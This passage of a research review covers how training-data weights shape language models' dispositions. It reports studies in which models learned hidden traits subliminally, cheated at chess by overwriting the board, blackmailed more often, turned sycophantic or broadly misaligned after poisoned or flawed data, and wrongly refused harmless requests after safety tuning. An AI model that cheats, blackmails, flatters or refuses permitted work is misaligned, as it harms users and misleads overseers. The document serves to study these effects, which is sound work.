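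Feng and colleagues also found that asking about the trait directly can fail to reveal it. When prompted for a favourite animal in one word, many student models output "Qwen", the name of their own model family, but they included the teacher's animal when prompted for a story.

More consequential behaviours than a preference for owls can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher model to cheat at computer chess, for instance by overwriting the position on the board, and trained students from the same base model on number sequences the teacher generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. Students of teachers without the cheating tendency tried to cheat in at most 7.3 per cent.

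The amount of teacher-written data is especially important for anyone setting weights. Dong and colleagues tested students of a teacher with an "evil" system prompt. The students had trained only on filtered data unrelated to that trait, and both people and language models judged whether their answers were unsafe. The language models rated 10.7 per cent of answers unsafe with 10,000 training examples, 23.0 per cent with 20,000 and 33.7 per cent with 40,000, compared with 2.0 per cent for a control student whose teacher had no such prompt. A small pilot would have understated the problem. It might also have pointed to the wrong trait, because students of teachers that preferred tigers sometimes preferred lions when trained on little data.

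Dong and colleagues then kept the training length at 60,000 examples and varied how many of them were distinct. Transfer increased with the number of distinct examples. Giving a teacher-written source more weight should therefore pass on more of the teacher's traits when the weight comes from new text than when it comes from repeated text.

A teacher can even transmit a trait without writing anything. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment with 740,000 existing preference pairs. Each pair was scored by how much an instruction describing an unwanted trait increased a small model's preference for the response already marked as better, and the scores were used to select 25,000 pairs. Preference tuning on these pairs made several different student models more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on the instruction, than tuning on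 a random selection did. Selecting pairs gives the rest zero weight, so a judge model with an unnoticed bias could pass it on just by choosing which data to use.

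## How new weights are chosen

Once a developer has a score for a trained model, they use it to choose new weights, either by judgement or with a formula that proposes the next mixture. Some formulas use a score for a finished model. Others change the weights during training, and these mostly replace people's ratings with something a program can compute quickly, such as the loss.

### Manual adjustment

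In *MergeMix*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) wrote out the manual procedure as an algorithm to compare an automatic method with it. A team starts from a mixture that has worked before, trains a model on it and runs a set of benchmarks. Where scores have fallen or stalled, the team raises the share of the matching source, such as maths data for maths scores. They train again on the new mixture, and after a fixed number of rounds they keep the mixture that scored best.

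In the comparison, the team adjusted four broad sources: maths, code, instruction examples, and web text combined with everything else. They ran ten rounds on a model with 8 billion parameters, using 200 billion tokens per round, so the search took 2 trillion tokens, as many as the model's whole pretraining. The best mixture the team chose by judgement averaged 57.9 on the benchmarks, against 54.2 for sampling the sources in proportion to their size. Wang and colleagues also fitted a regression to the results of the same ten runs, and the mixture it predicted to be best scored 58.1, only 0.2 points higher than the team's choice.

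The procedure is weakest when people match scores to sources by name. Code scores were highest when code made up almost the whole mixture, but maths scores were highest with a blend of maths, instruction examples and web text. Adding maths data whenever maths scores fall can therefore move the mixture away from the best one for maths. Character traits such as warmth are harder still, because no source is named after them and people have to guess which of several sources is responsible. But people can use evidence that can't be entered into a formula, such as an expert tester's remark that a model feels slightly off.

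### DUET: searching with a single noisy score

*DUET* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where a developer cannot read users' conversations, for instance because of encryption, and receives only a rough score for each model, such as the average user rating or the time people spend in the app. In each round, a program proposes a mixture, selects examples to fill it, fine-tunes a model on them and records the model's score.

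Every round starts training from the same original checkpoint because the method treats the score as a function of the current mixture alone. If training continued from the previous round's model, the score would also depend on all the earlier mixtures.

To predict the scores of untested mixtures, the program uses a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that gives every possible mixture a predicted score and a measure of uncertainty, on the assumption that similar mixtures get similar scores. The similarity of two mixtures r and s is

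κ(r, s) = exp(−‖r − s‖² / 2m²)

where ‖r − s‖ is the distance between the two lists of shares. Similarity is 1 for identical mixtures and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed set by m, which the program estimates from the scores so far.

Let y be the list of scores for the mixtures tested so far, measured from their average. Let K be the table of similarities between those mixtures, and k(r) the list of similarities between a new mixture r and each of them. The predicted score μ and its variance σ² are then

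μ(r) = k(r)ᵀ(K + ζI)⁻¹y

σ²(r) = 1 − k(r)ᵀ(K + ζI)⁻¹k(r)

where I is the identity matrix and ζ represents the noise in the scores. The prediction is a weighted sum of the scores already collected, in which tested mixtures close to r generally count most. The uncertainty is small near tested mixtures and large far from them.

The program then tests the mixture with the highest value of μ(r) + βσ(r). Raising β shifts the choice from mixtures with good predicted scores towards mixtures about which little is known. Chen and colleagues write the rule for a loss, so they subtract the uncertainty term and look for the lowest value.

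With a single tested mixture, the formulas reduce to μ = κy/(1 + ζ) and σ² = 1 − κ²/(1 + ζ). Suppose that mixture scored one unit above average and ζ is 0.25. A nearby candidate with a similarity of 0.8 has a predicted score of 0.64 and an uncertainty of 0.70. A distant candidate with a similarity of 0.1 has a predicted score of 0.08 and an uncertainty of almost 1. If β is 0.5, the value used in the experiments, μ + βσ is 0.99 for the nearby candidate and 0.58 for the distant one, so the nearby one is chosen. If β is 3, the totals are 2.74 and 3.07, so the distant one is chosen.

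The noise term also reduces the effect of lucky scores on the program's predictions. With 400 ratings per model, as in the earlier calculation, a score has a standard error of 2.5 points. If the true scores of different mixtures typically vary by 2 points, ζ is 2.5²/2², or about 1.56. After a single test in which a model scored 5 points above average, the program would then predict a true advantage of only about 2 points. This corrects for random noise but not for bias, such as users' tendency to rate agreeable answers higher.

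#### Selecting examples within each source

A share of 20 per cent determines how many examples a source supplies, but not which ones. DUET can use various selection methods, and Chen and colleagues mostly used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example helps a model on other examples. They set aside 10 per cent of each source, fine-tuned a separate model on the rest, and scored every training example by

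gᵥᵀH⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the training example, gᵥ is the gradient on the held-out examples, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. With this sign, a high score means training on the example should lower the loss on the held-out examples.

The program computes the scores once and turns them into sampling probabilities. In each round, it uses those probabilities to draw examples from each source until it has filled that source's proposed share. Taking the highest-scoring examples worked less well, partly because every round would then use the same few.

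The scores measure how well an example represents its own source, because the developer has no user conversations to compare it with. The scores can identify garbled text but not the answers that users would like. Using influence scores to remove poor examples still raised DUET's result on one benchmark from 60.1 to 64.3 when Chen and colleagues trained all the parameters of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

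### DUET's TruthfulQA run

In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 10,000 examples per round. The nine sources were WikiText and eight question-and-answer datasets covering maths, medicine, science, trivia and common sense. The program first tested 50 random mixtures to give the Gaussian process starting data, then ran ten rounds using mixtures it selected.

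One target benchmark was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. The nine sources included training examples from TruthfulQA, so a good search should have found them useful. Chen and colleagues give the shares for each round of this run, which they say started from an equal mixture rather than 50 random ones.

| Round | Mixture, in per cent | Score |
|---|---|---|
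| 1 | Every source 11 | 47 |
| 2 | TruthfulQA 100 | 52 |
| 3 | TruthfulQA 62, WikiText 38 | 53 |
| 4 | TruthfulQA 48, HellaSwag 13, four others 8 to 11 each | 54 |
| 5 | TriviaQA 60, CommonsenseQA 28, TruthfulQA 12 | 48 |
| 6 | TruthfulQA 71, TriviaQA 17, WikiText 10, HellaSwag 2 | 57 |
| 7 | TruthfulQA 50, SciQ 16, CommonsenseQA 11, GSM8K 10, two others 6 to 7 each | 51 |
| 8 | CommonsenseQA 80, GSM8K 16, PubMedQA 4 | 58 |
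| 9 | TruthfulQA 84, WikiText 8, three others 2 to 3 each | 60 |
| 10 | GSM8K 90, SciQ 10 | 40 |

The program went directly from the equal mixture to TruthfulQA alone, which raised the score by 5 points. Chen and colleagues attribute this move partly to chance, since such searches tend to try extreme mixtures early. Blending in other sources raised the score slightly in rounds 3 and 4, but a mixture made up mostly of trivia lowered it to 48 in round 5. Going back to 71 per cent TruthfulQA raised it to 57, and a broader blend in round 7 lowered it to 51.

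In round 8, the program tried a mixture with no TruthfulQA data, which scored 58. The mixture in round 9 was 84 per cent TruthfulQA and produced the best score, 60. The last round tested a mixture that was 90 per cent GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the score dropped to 40, well below the starting point. This drop did not affect the final result, because the program returns the best mixture it has tested.

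The scores do not follow a simple curve as the share of TruthfulQA data changes. Mixtures with 48, 50 and 62 per cent TruthfulQA scored 54, 51 and 53, while mixtures with none scored either 58 or 40, depending on what else they contained. Only one model was trained on each mixture, so it is hard to tell which of these differences would recur in a second run. The winning score is the highest of ten, so it probably includes some luck.

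In a separate comparison, a model trained for longer on TruthfulQA alone scored 59.0, against 59.8 for DUET, so a developer who already knew what users wanted would have gained very little from the search. DUET is more useful when the right source is unknown or missing. When GSM8K was the target and its data was removed from the sources, DUET's final mixture was 41 per cent WikiText, 38 per cent science questions and 12 per cent trivia, with small shares of other sources. That mixture scored 84.2, compared with 64.4 for an equal mixture trained on more tokens and 86.1 for training on GSM8K itself.

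### What DUET would need with real users

DUET is meant for feedback such as user ratings, but these experiments used benchmark performance instead, with some randomness because the models sampled their answers. The best and worst mixtures in the TruthfulQA run differed by 20 points, which is far easier to detect than the differences of a few points that developers often look for in ratings.

Each fine-tuning run took about an hour on one graphics processor, so the ten rounds took about ten hours. At the same pace, the 50 starting mixtures would add 50 hours. With real users, collecting ratings would be the larger burden. Sixty models would need 24,000 ratings at 400 each, and some users would have to talk to models as poor as the one in round 10.

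Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the gap between the average result and the best possible one as the number of rounds grows. The limit is tighter when the program trains several models per round, each on a different selection of examples. The main experiments use only one selection per round. In that case the limit does not shrink to zero, so the proof does not guarantee that the search will find the best mixture.

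The assumption that similar mixtures produce similar behaviour could also fail for dispositions. In Google DeepMind's experiment, 89 responses out of 10,000 were enough to increase blackmail, but the Gaussian process would predict almost identical behaviour from two mixtures that differ by less than 1 per cent.

### Adjusting weights from the training loss

A developer can change the weights during a single run instead of training many models. DoReMi, an early automatic method from 2023, raised the weight of sources on which a small model had a higher loss than a reference model. Newer methods avoid training a reference model.

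*DYNAMIXSFT* (Shin, Ji and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of data source as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide their plays between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay more. Each source corresponds to a machine, and the reward for choosing it is how quickly the model learns from it.

Every 50 steps, the program takes a small batch from each source and makes a temporary training step on it. It measures the proportional drop in loss on that batch and then undoes the step. It rescales these drops so that the best source gets a reward of 1 and the worst gets 0, and updates a running average Q for each source:

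new Q = αQ + (1 − α) × reward

With α at 0.95, a single reward changes the average by at most 0.05, which limits the effect of a lucky batch. The program then draws from source i with probability

pᵢ = (1 − γ) × sᵢ exp(βQᵢ) / Σⱼ sⱼ exp(βQⱼ) + γ/k

where sᵢ is the source's original share, k is the number of sources, and β controls how strongly the rewards count. The term γ/k guarantees every source a minimum share.

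Suppose two sources have original shares of 80 and 20 per cent, and their running average rewards are 0.2 and 0.6. With β at 4 and γ at 0.3, as in the one-billion-parameter experiments, the smaller source's share rises to 54 per cent. With equal rewards it would still have risen to 29 per cent because of the guaranteed minimum. The minimum matters most for tiny sources. In a collection of 16 sources, one with an original share of 0.3 per cent starts with about 2.1 per cent, seven times as much. If that source is a few hundred examples of a company's preferred style, γ could affect the model's manner before any reward has arrived.

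Shin and colleagues tested the method on two public collections of instruction data. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the older collection, the average over ten benchmarks rose from 50.0 with the original shares to 52.6 with the new ones. Coding and maths scores rose, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 61.8 to 59.8. The original shares were an important part of the formula. Without them, the one-billion-parameter model averaged 25.9, compared with 27.7 for the full method and 26.7 for keeping the original shares unchanged.

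The stated extra compute is 12.7 per cent of a normal training run, but this counts only one forward pass (one computation of the loss) per source. The temporary step also needs a gradient. Counting it as a full training step, followed by another forward pass to measure the new loss, would raise the extra compute to about 51 per cent with 19 sources, still much less than training ten models.

This reward measures how fast the model learns to imitate a source, whether or not anyone wants more of what the source teaches. It is not feedback on the model's outputs. A source full of stock phrases could receive high rewards because such phrases are easy to learn.

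A source's training loss does not clearly indicate whether to raise or lower its weight. *DomainPilot* (Zhang, 2026) fits a curve to each source's loss during training and raises the weight of sources that the model learns slowly. Shin and colleagues instead favour sources on which the loss drops quickly. Both report better benchmark scores. Zhang's formula cut the share of chat data because the loss on that data levelled off fastest, although the fitted curve explained only 18 per cent of the variation in that loss. Zhang's tests covered knowledge, maths, code and tool use, so they could not show whether the model had become worse at conversation. Zhang also did not measure safety, although the mixture included safety data.

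### Following the gradient towards a target

A developer can avoid this ambiguity by choosing examples of the desired behaviour and raising the weight of sources that help the model imitate them. FastMix, the method of Tan and colleagues, does this with the dot product from the account of side effects above. Let v be the gradient of the loss on the target examples and gᵢ the gradient on source i. After some ordinary training steps, the program updates each weight by

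new wᵢ = wᵢ + c(v·gᵢ)

where c is a small step size, and the weights must stay non-negative and sum to one. Sources that lower the target loss therefore gain weight, and sources that raise it lose weight.

The developer finds the data weights by training one small model, then uses them to train a larger one. In a fine-tuning test with eight kinds of data, the search took 2.2 GPU-hours, compared with more than 115 for two methods that fit predictions to many trial runs. The final seven-billion-parameter model averaged 65.4 on maths, coding and science benchmarks, 5.5 points above the next best method.

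The update needs a target with a gradient, and user ratings do not have one. Neither does accuracy, which stays the same until the parameters change enough to flip an answer. Tan and colleagues tried to estimate gradients for such scores by making small changes and observing the effect, but the search rarely converged. They recommend using the loss on good answers instead. A developer who wanted a warmer model would therefore have to write warm answers and measure the loss on them, even though average loss is only loosely linked to behaviour.

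Tan and colleagues also list problems from industrial use. Models with fewer than 500 million parameters gave noisy weights. The method failed on short target answers, because their gradients differed too much from those of long pretraining documents, until the team joined several answers together. The search tended to concentrate weight on a few sources, and the mathematical penalty the team had added to prevent this did little on industrial data. A fixed cap worked better, such as letting no source appear more than three times as often as its original size would imply.

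### Learning a weight for every example

FastMix measures the effect of one training step at a time, so it can favour data that helps immediately over data that helps later. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect over many steps and gives each training example its own weight.

All the weights start at 1. The program trains a model and computes how the target loss at the end of training would change if each example's weight had been slightly different. This derivative is called a metagradient because it is computed back through the training process. The program lowers the weights of examples that made the target loss worse, raises those of examples that improved it, and continues training with the new weights. To save computation, Driss and colleagues divided most training runs into 10 or 20 segments and updated the weights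 after each one.

Segments of only a step or so worked much worse. This result may not apply to FastMix, which also uses a single step, because FastMix sets only a few source weights. Each weight is based on many examples, so errors for individual examples have more chance to cancel out. Tan and colleagues also found that one step was the most stable choice with their tools, because longer calculations needed too much memory.

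Driss and colleagues trained reward models with 500 million parameters on 155,577 comparisons of chatbot answers, made by users of Arena, a public site for comparing models. For one target, they chose comparisons in maths, science and coding that qualified people or automatic checkers had judged. Without learned weights, the reward model's loss on new comparisons of this kind was 0.663, hardly better than the 0.693 it would get by guessing. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557.

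The method also reduced the influence of comparisons that Arena suspected came from bots. Adding labels from a Gemini model to the human labels made the reward model worse when all labels had equal weight, but gave the best result when the weights were learned.

Weights learned separately for each example can't be applied to new data, so Driss and colleagues also trained a formula that calculates a weight from the text of the prompt and the two answers. It has 4,609 parameters, regardless of the dataset's size. They trained it with the 500-million-parameter model, but it also improved reward models of up to 7 billion parameters, including when they added comparisons that the formula had never been trained on.

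The target does not have to resemble the training loss. In one experiment, Driss and colleagues chose weights to make the reward model's ranking of chatbots match the ranking from people's votes. The correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.541 to 0.625, while training the reward model directly on the ranking gave 0.325. So a score too crude to train a model on can still be useful for choosing its training data.

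In one comparison, data selection also appeared to have a side effect on style. Several older methods keep only the examples with the highest estimated value. When Driss and colleagues used them to keep a small fraction of the data, the preferred answers in the remaining comparisons tended to be longer. They suggest that the reward model then learned to use length as a shortcut, which would explain the sharp rise in its loss. A chatbot trained with such a reward model could become wordier even if its developer never chose length as a goal, but Driss and colleagues did not test this because they trained only reward models.

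### Training a policy to set the weights

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Agent*, trained a small neural network (2.1 million parameters) to choose mixtures. The network takes the list of mixtures used so far in a run, with the language model's score after each one, and outputs the next mixture.

Yang and colleagues produced the network's training data by training small language models on 384 randomly generated sequences of mixtures. After every change of mixture, they measured the probability that the model gave to correct answers from MMLU and from MATH, a set of competition problems. The network learned from these records, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. It could not try out new mixtures at this stage, so it might have learned to choose an untested mixture because its value was overestimated. To prevent this, the training method penalised high value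 estimates for mixtures unlike those in the records.

They then used the network to guide further training of three-billion-parameter models on maths. Before this training, one model averaged 52.8 on general benchmarks and 8.9 on maths. Training on maths data alone raised its maths score to 32.8 but cut its general score to 41.4. When the network chose how to mix one general and one mathematical source, the model scored 33.0 on maths and 54.0 on the general benchmarks. For another model, the network's mixtures preserved general ability, but the maths score was about 2 points lower than with maths data alone.

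The 384 small training runs take a lot of compute at the start, but a developer can reuse the resulting network in later projects. Yang and colleagues applied the same network to other models and to code without retraining it. It is unclear whether it would also work for a score such as warmth, since it learned only from the probabilities of correct answers.

### Letting a judge set the weights

A judge model can also set weights directly. *JudgeMix* (Hsieh, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents, which complete a task through a series of actions such as searching a calendar and sending an email. At each step, the model in training proposes an action, and a judge decides whether it is correct and useful. If the judge accepts the action, the task continues with it; otherwise, a stronger expert model supplies a replacement.

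The expert also provides an example action for every step, whatever the judge decided. During fine-tuning, examples from steps where the model failed get a weight of 1. Examples from steps where it succeeded get a lower weight w, between 0 and 1, which the developer can choose with a validation set. Training therefore focuses mostly on correcting mistakes, and the model is pushed less to copy the expert where its own approach already worked.

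Hsieh and colleagues report gains of up to 8 and 10 percentage points on two sets of tool-use tasks, compared with ordinary training on the expert's demonstrations. The weights apply to single steps, not whole sources, and the experiments measured whether the agents completed their tasks. The same idea might limit side effects on style, because training would push the model less towards the expert's manner where its own answers are acceptable. But the judge is usually the expert model itself, so it may reject good actions because they differ from what it would have done.

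### Comparing the methods

| Method | Tested by | Models trained to find the weights | Signal used to set the weights | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual adjustment | Wang and colleagues | 10 at full size | Benchmark scores, interpreted by people | Benchmark scores |
| DUET | Chen and colleagues | 10, plus 50 to start the search | One score per model | Question-answering accuracy |
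| DynamixSFT | Shin and colleagues | None beyond the final run | Drop in loss on each source | Ten benchmarks |
| FastMix | Tan and colleagues | 1 small model | Loss on target examples | Benchmark scores |
| Metagradients | Driss and colleagues | 1 small model, usually over several runs | Loss or ranking on target preferences | Reward-model loss and rankings |
| Data Mixing Agent | Yang and colleagues | 384 small models | Probability of correct answers | General and maths benchmarks |
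| JudgeMix | Hsieh and colleagues | One for each value of w tried | Judge's verdict on each step | Task completion |

None of these experiments used weights chosen to change a model's style or dispositions, or tested whether the new weights made a chatbot warmer, more flattering or more likely to refuse. The closest benchmarks were TruthfulQA and a test of whether models follow formatting instructions. A higher TruthfulQA score after training on TruthfulQA examples is weak evidence that a model has become more honest in general.

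Manual adjustment and DUET could use a disposition score as they are, because they need only one number for each finished model. With DUET, though, the developer has to decide in advance how to combine several behaviours into that number. A search that scores only one behaviour can choose extreme weights. If the effects in the earlier worked example stayed linear at every share, a search that scored only wrongful refusals would give all the weight to chat and none to code or safety data. Adding warmth to the score with a fixed importance would not solve this, because a weighted sum of linear effects is also linear, so a single source would still score best unless there was an exact tie.

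Limits work better than fixed importances here. If the developer requires unneeded code to stay constant and lets warmth rise by at most 3 points, the search would stop at the 5-point move from safety to chat in the earlier example. The developer has to measure each behaviour they want to protect separately, and the search can still change any behaviour they don't measure.

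## How style and dispositions change with a source's share

Some experiments have varied the amount of one kind of training data and then tested the model for refusals, flattery or harmful answers. They are the most direct evidence of how a data weight affects a model's dispositions. But most tested only two to six amounts, and several trained only one model per amount.

### Style and personality

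Researchers studying style have mostly examined which data produces a given character, and much less often how much of it a model needs. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately malicious ones. They described each character in about ten first-person statements. A larger model answered prompts in that character, and preference tuning made the small model more likely to produce those answers than its own. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train each small model on 12,000 texts it had written in its new character, either describing itself or talking to a copy of itself.

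Maiya and colleagues measured the change by telling each model to adopt one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, without revealing which. A judge model then guessed the choice from the response. They used 25,000 of these choices to rank about 150 traits. Training for the loving character raised the average correlation between the three models' rankings from 0.44 to 0.87, so the same training gave three different models much the same personality.

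The study compared training with all of the self-written texts and with none of them, but it did not test intermediate shares of any source. In one test, the original model answered a question and the trained model continued the conversation. Models trained without the self-written texts slipped back into the original model's manner more often. A classifier's score for recognising the character from the continuation, where 1 is perfect, was 0.66 without those texts and 0.86 with them for Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.79 and 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B. Maiya and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether fewer texts would have done as well.

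Character training can also change scores on reasoning tests, though not always because of the character. Llama's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 59.2 to 41.9 with the malicious character and only to 58.4 with the loving one. The malicious character's description called for misleading advice, so much of the drop may come from the model having learned to give misleading answers rather than from an inability to reason. Qwen's score on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, rose by 8 to 11 points with all three characters tested, including the malicious one, so kindness can't explain the gain.

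*Experiences Build Characters* (2026), one of the few studies of personality and pretraining data, continued the pretraining of models on text from different fields. It linked the resulting personality scores to features of the wording, such as the proportion of commands and the range of vocabulary. The model trained on scientific and mathematical text came out agreeable but unimaginative. However, text from different fields differs in many ways at once, so these links do not show which feature caused the change.

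### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

Refusals are easier to count than warmth, and researchers have varied the amount of safety data much more often. Early results suggested that a small amount has a large effect. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up about 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data and the model responded safely to about 95 per cent of harmful prompts.

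Safety data usually makes a model refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, measured both effects in a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. They kept 1,539 refusals and 280 examples of helping with legitimate requests, and added enough general data to make up between 10 and 60 per cent of the mixture. The table gives the results as numbers of test prompts, with the share of refusals calculated from the size of each mixture.

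| General data | Refusals in the mixture | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 16 of 16 | 11 of 34 |
| 30% | 59% | 16 of 16 | 5 of 34 |
| 40% | 51% | 15 of 16 | 3 of 34 |
| 50% | 42% | 14 of 16 | 2 of 34 |
| 60% | 34% | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

The drop from 11 wrongful refusals to 2 is probably real. The rise at 60 per cent comes from two prompts and could easily be chance, as Menezes and colleagues acknowledge. They trained only one model at each share. The training set also grew from about 2,000 examples to about 4,500 as they added general data, so the models with more general data trained for longer.

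The team had already seen the effect of shares by accident. In an earlier version, they greatly increased the number of refusal examples but kept only 200 general examples. General data fell from about 49 to 10.6 per cent of the mixture, and the model wrongly refused 17 of the 34 harmless prompts, nearly twice as many as before. The version they finally chose had 48.3 per cent general data. On a larger test, it refused 97.2 per cent of 218 harmful requests and 9.2 per cent of 184 harmless ones.

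The trade-off can be much worse when a mixture contains only refusals. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer ordinary questions about politics. After training on about 40,000 refusals, the model refused 84.75 per cent of manipulative requests, up from 9.47 per cent. Unsafe responses on three general safety tests fell from 26.26 to 0.14 per cent. But the model also refused 74 per cent of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, up from 2 per cent.

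Adding harmless examples reduced the damage, but the choice of examples made a large difference even at the same share. In one comparison, harmless prompts made up about 13 per cent of the data. The wrongful refusal rate was 15.2 per cent when the answers came from an outside dataset and 5.2 per cent when Qwen3-8B had written them and a checker had confirmed that they were not refusals. López-Ávila and colleagues also rewrote manipulative requests as harmless ones on the same subject. Adding about 5,000 of these cut refusals of similar harmless requests from 32.9 to 4.2 per cent, while refusals of their harmful counterparts fell only from 91.9 to 87.7 per cent. The harmless examples trained the model to keep its original output probabilities rather than to imitate one answer, so ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixtures might give different results.

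*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes much of the trade-off to wording that harmful and harmless requests share. It found that harmless examples less similar to the harmful data led to more refusals overall but fewer successful attacks. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that safety examples that only explain why a request is a problem led to fewer wrongful refusals than examples that include an explicit refusal, at every dataset size from 256 to 2,048 examples.

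Adding safety data can make a model less safe. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety data while fine-tuning models on school maths problems. Raising the share of one safety dataset, BeaverTails, made the models less safe. A few examples from another, Aegis, sharply reduced successful attacks, but adding more sometimes increased them again. *DataRx* suggests that BeaverTails contains poor examples, and that the Aegis selection covered too few kinds of risk, so the model overfitted to them. Safer models also generally refused more harmless requests.

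*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 finished models between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. One of them, Airavata, refused 40.7 per cent of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7 per cent of harmful ones. This is compatible with the trade-off seen when varying one source within a single mixture, because finished models differ in all their data, and some developers have found sources that separate harmful from harmless requests much better than others.

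### Misalignment from bad examples

A small share of harmful examples can teach a model the harmful behaviour they demonstrate. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on 1,000 examples, mostly maths problems, and replaced some of them with harmful material. The model's harmful score was 2.2 with no harmful examples, 16.2 at 10 per cent, 57.3 at 30 per cent and 71.3 at 50 per cent. Maths accuracy fell only from 41.1 to 37.1, so a developer who tracked only the task score might not have noticed the increase in harmful behaviour.

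Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples causes broadly harmful behaviour, seems to need a larger share. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the proportion of bad ones. They asked the resulting models unrelated questions, such as how to make money quickly, and counted answers that were malicious or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Mild misalignment appeared at 25 per cent when the bad examples were subtly wrong health advice, and at 75 per cent when they were insecure code.

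Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment with GPT-4o, again using 6,000 examples. The models were trained on wrong financial or legal advice, and the table shows what percentage of their answers to unrelated questions a judge model rated as evil.

| Incorrect examples | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Legal, obvious errors | Legal, subtle errors |
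|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22.5 | 38.9 | 29.7 | 46.5 |
| 75% | 9.5 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 50% or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These results do not support the paper's warning that 10 to 25 per cent incorrect data makes a model much less safe. The rate for code was zero at every share, and the health table adds no evidence because it repeats the finance figures. But models with a rate of zero could still be unsafe. The smallest rate above zero was 2.3 per cent, which would match one bad answer in 44. If the test had about 44 answers and none were bad, the true rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent. Misalignment might also appear only on prompts that resemble the bad examples.

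The paper has better evidence that answer quality fell. Judges rated 89 per cent of the original GPT-4o's financial answers as excellent, but only 16 per cent after training on data with 10 per cent obvious errors. The result doesn't establish that the errors caused the drop, because Ouyang and colleagues used the original model as their example of 100 per cent correct data and did not fine-tune a model on correct answers alone. The drop could have come from imitating plainer training answers, whether or not they were right.

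#### How wrong the examples are

Two sources with the same share of errors can have very different effects. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on false but otherwise harmless answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sport. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness and trained a separate model on each. With the maths data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 per cent to over 60 per cent as the training answers became more wrong. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model had given the false answers a lower probability relative to the correct ones.

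They then taught the model single false statements about recent events. Some datasets came from instructions to assert the statement and never admit that it was false, while others described a world in which it was true. The second kind caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 statements. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2 per cent of the examples in any dataset, so screening for harmful content would not have found the problem.

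These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who found slightly more misalignment after training on subtle errors than on obvious ones. Part of the difference may come from scoring, because obvious errors led GPT-4o to give more absurd or satirical answers, which the OpenAI team classed as incoherent rather than misaligned. Ouyang and colleagues found that subtle errors did more harm than obvious ones when 90 per cent of the data was wrong, but less when 75 per cent was.

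#### How far the behaviour spreads

A developer might hope to find a share at which a model learns a behaviour on one topic without carrying it over to others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, suggest that this is difficult. They trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one topic and measured the same behaviour on other topics. They varied the number of examples, the learning rate and several other settings, but not the share of bad examples. If p is the rate on the training topic and q the rate on another topic, the results lay close to

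Φ⁻¹(q) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100 per cent. The numbers α and β depend on the pair of topics but were roughly the same for different models. For unsafe answers, training on medical advice and testing on do-it-yourself advice, the line explained 97 per cent of the variation.

Training less therefore reduced the spread mainly by weakening the behaviour on the training topic as well. Sycophancy spread most easily. Models trained to flatter users who asked legal questions did so about as often when the questions were about finance, security or sport. Unsafe answers spread less, and less predictably. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one model out and predicted its results from the others, their predictions explained a median of 94 per cent of the variation for sycophancy and 67 per cent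 for unsafe answers.

Which layers they trained had more effect on the slope. For medical and do-it-yourself advice, β was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. As an illustration, if α were zero and the model gave unsafe answers to 90 per cent of medical questions, it would give them to 79 per cent of do-it-yourself questions with the steeper slope and 68 per cent with the shallower one. If the medical rate were 10 per cent, the do-it-yourself rate would be 21 per cent with the steeper slope and 32 per cent with the shallower one, so the shallower slope lowers the do-it-yourself rate only once the model has learned the behaviour well. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference.

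#### Recovery with correct examples

Brief further training can nearly eliminate emergent misalignment. The OpenAI team took a GPT-4o model that had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it for another 35 steps, with four examples per step. That makes 140 examples, although the paper gives 120 in the text and 200 in a summary table. Training on secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent, and training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent.

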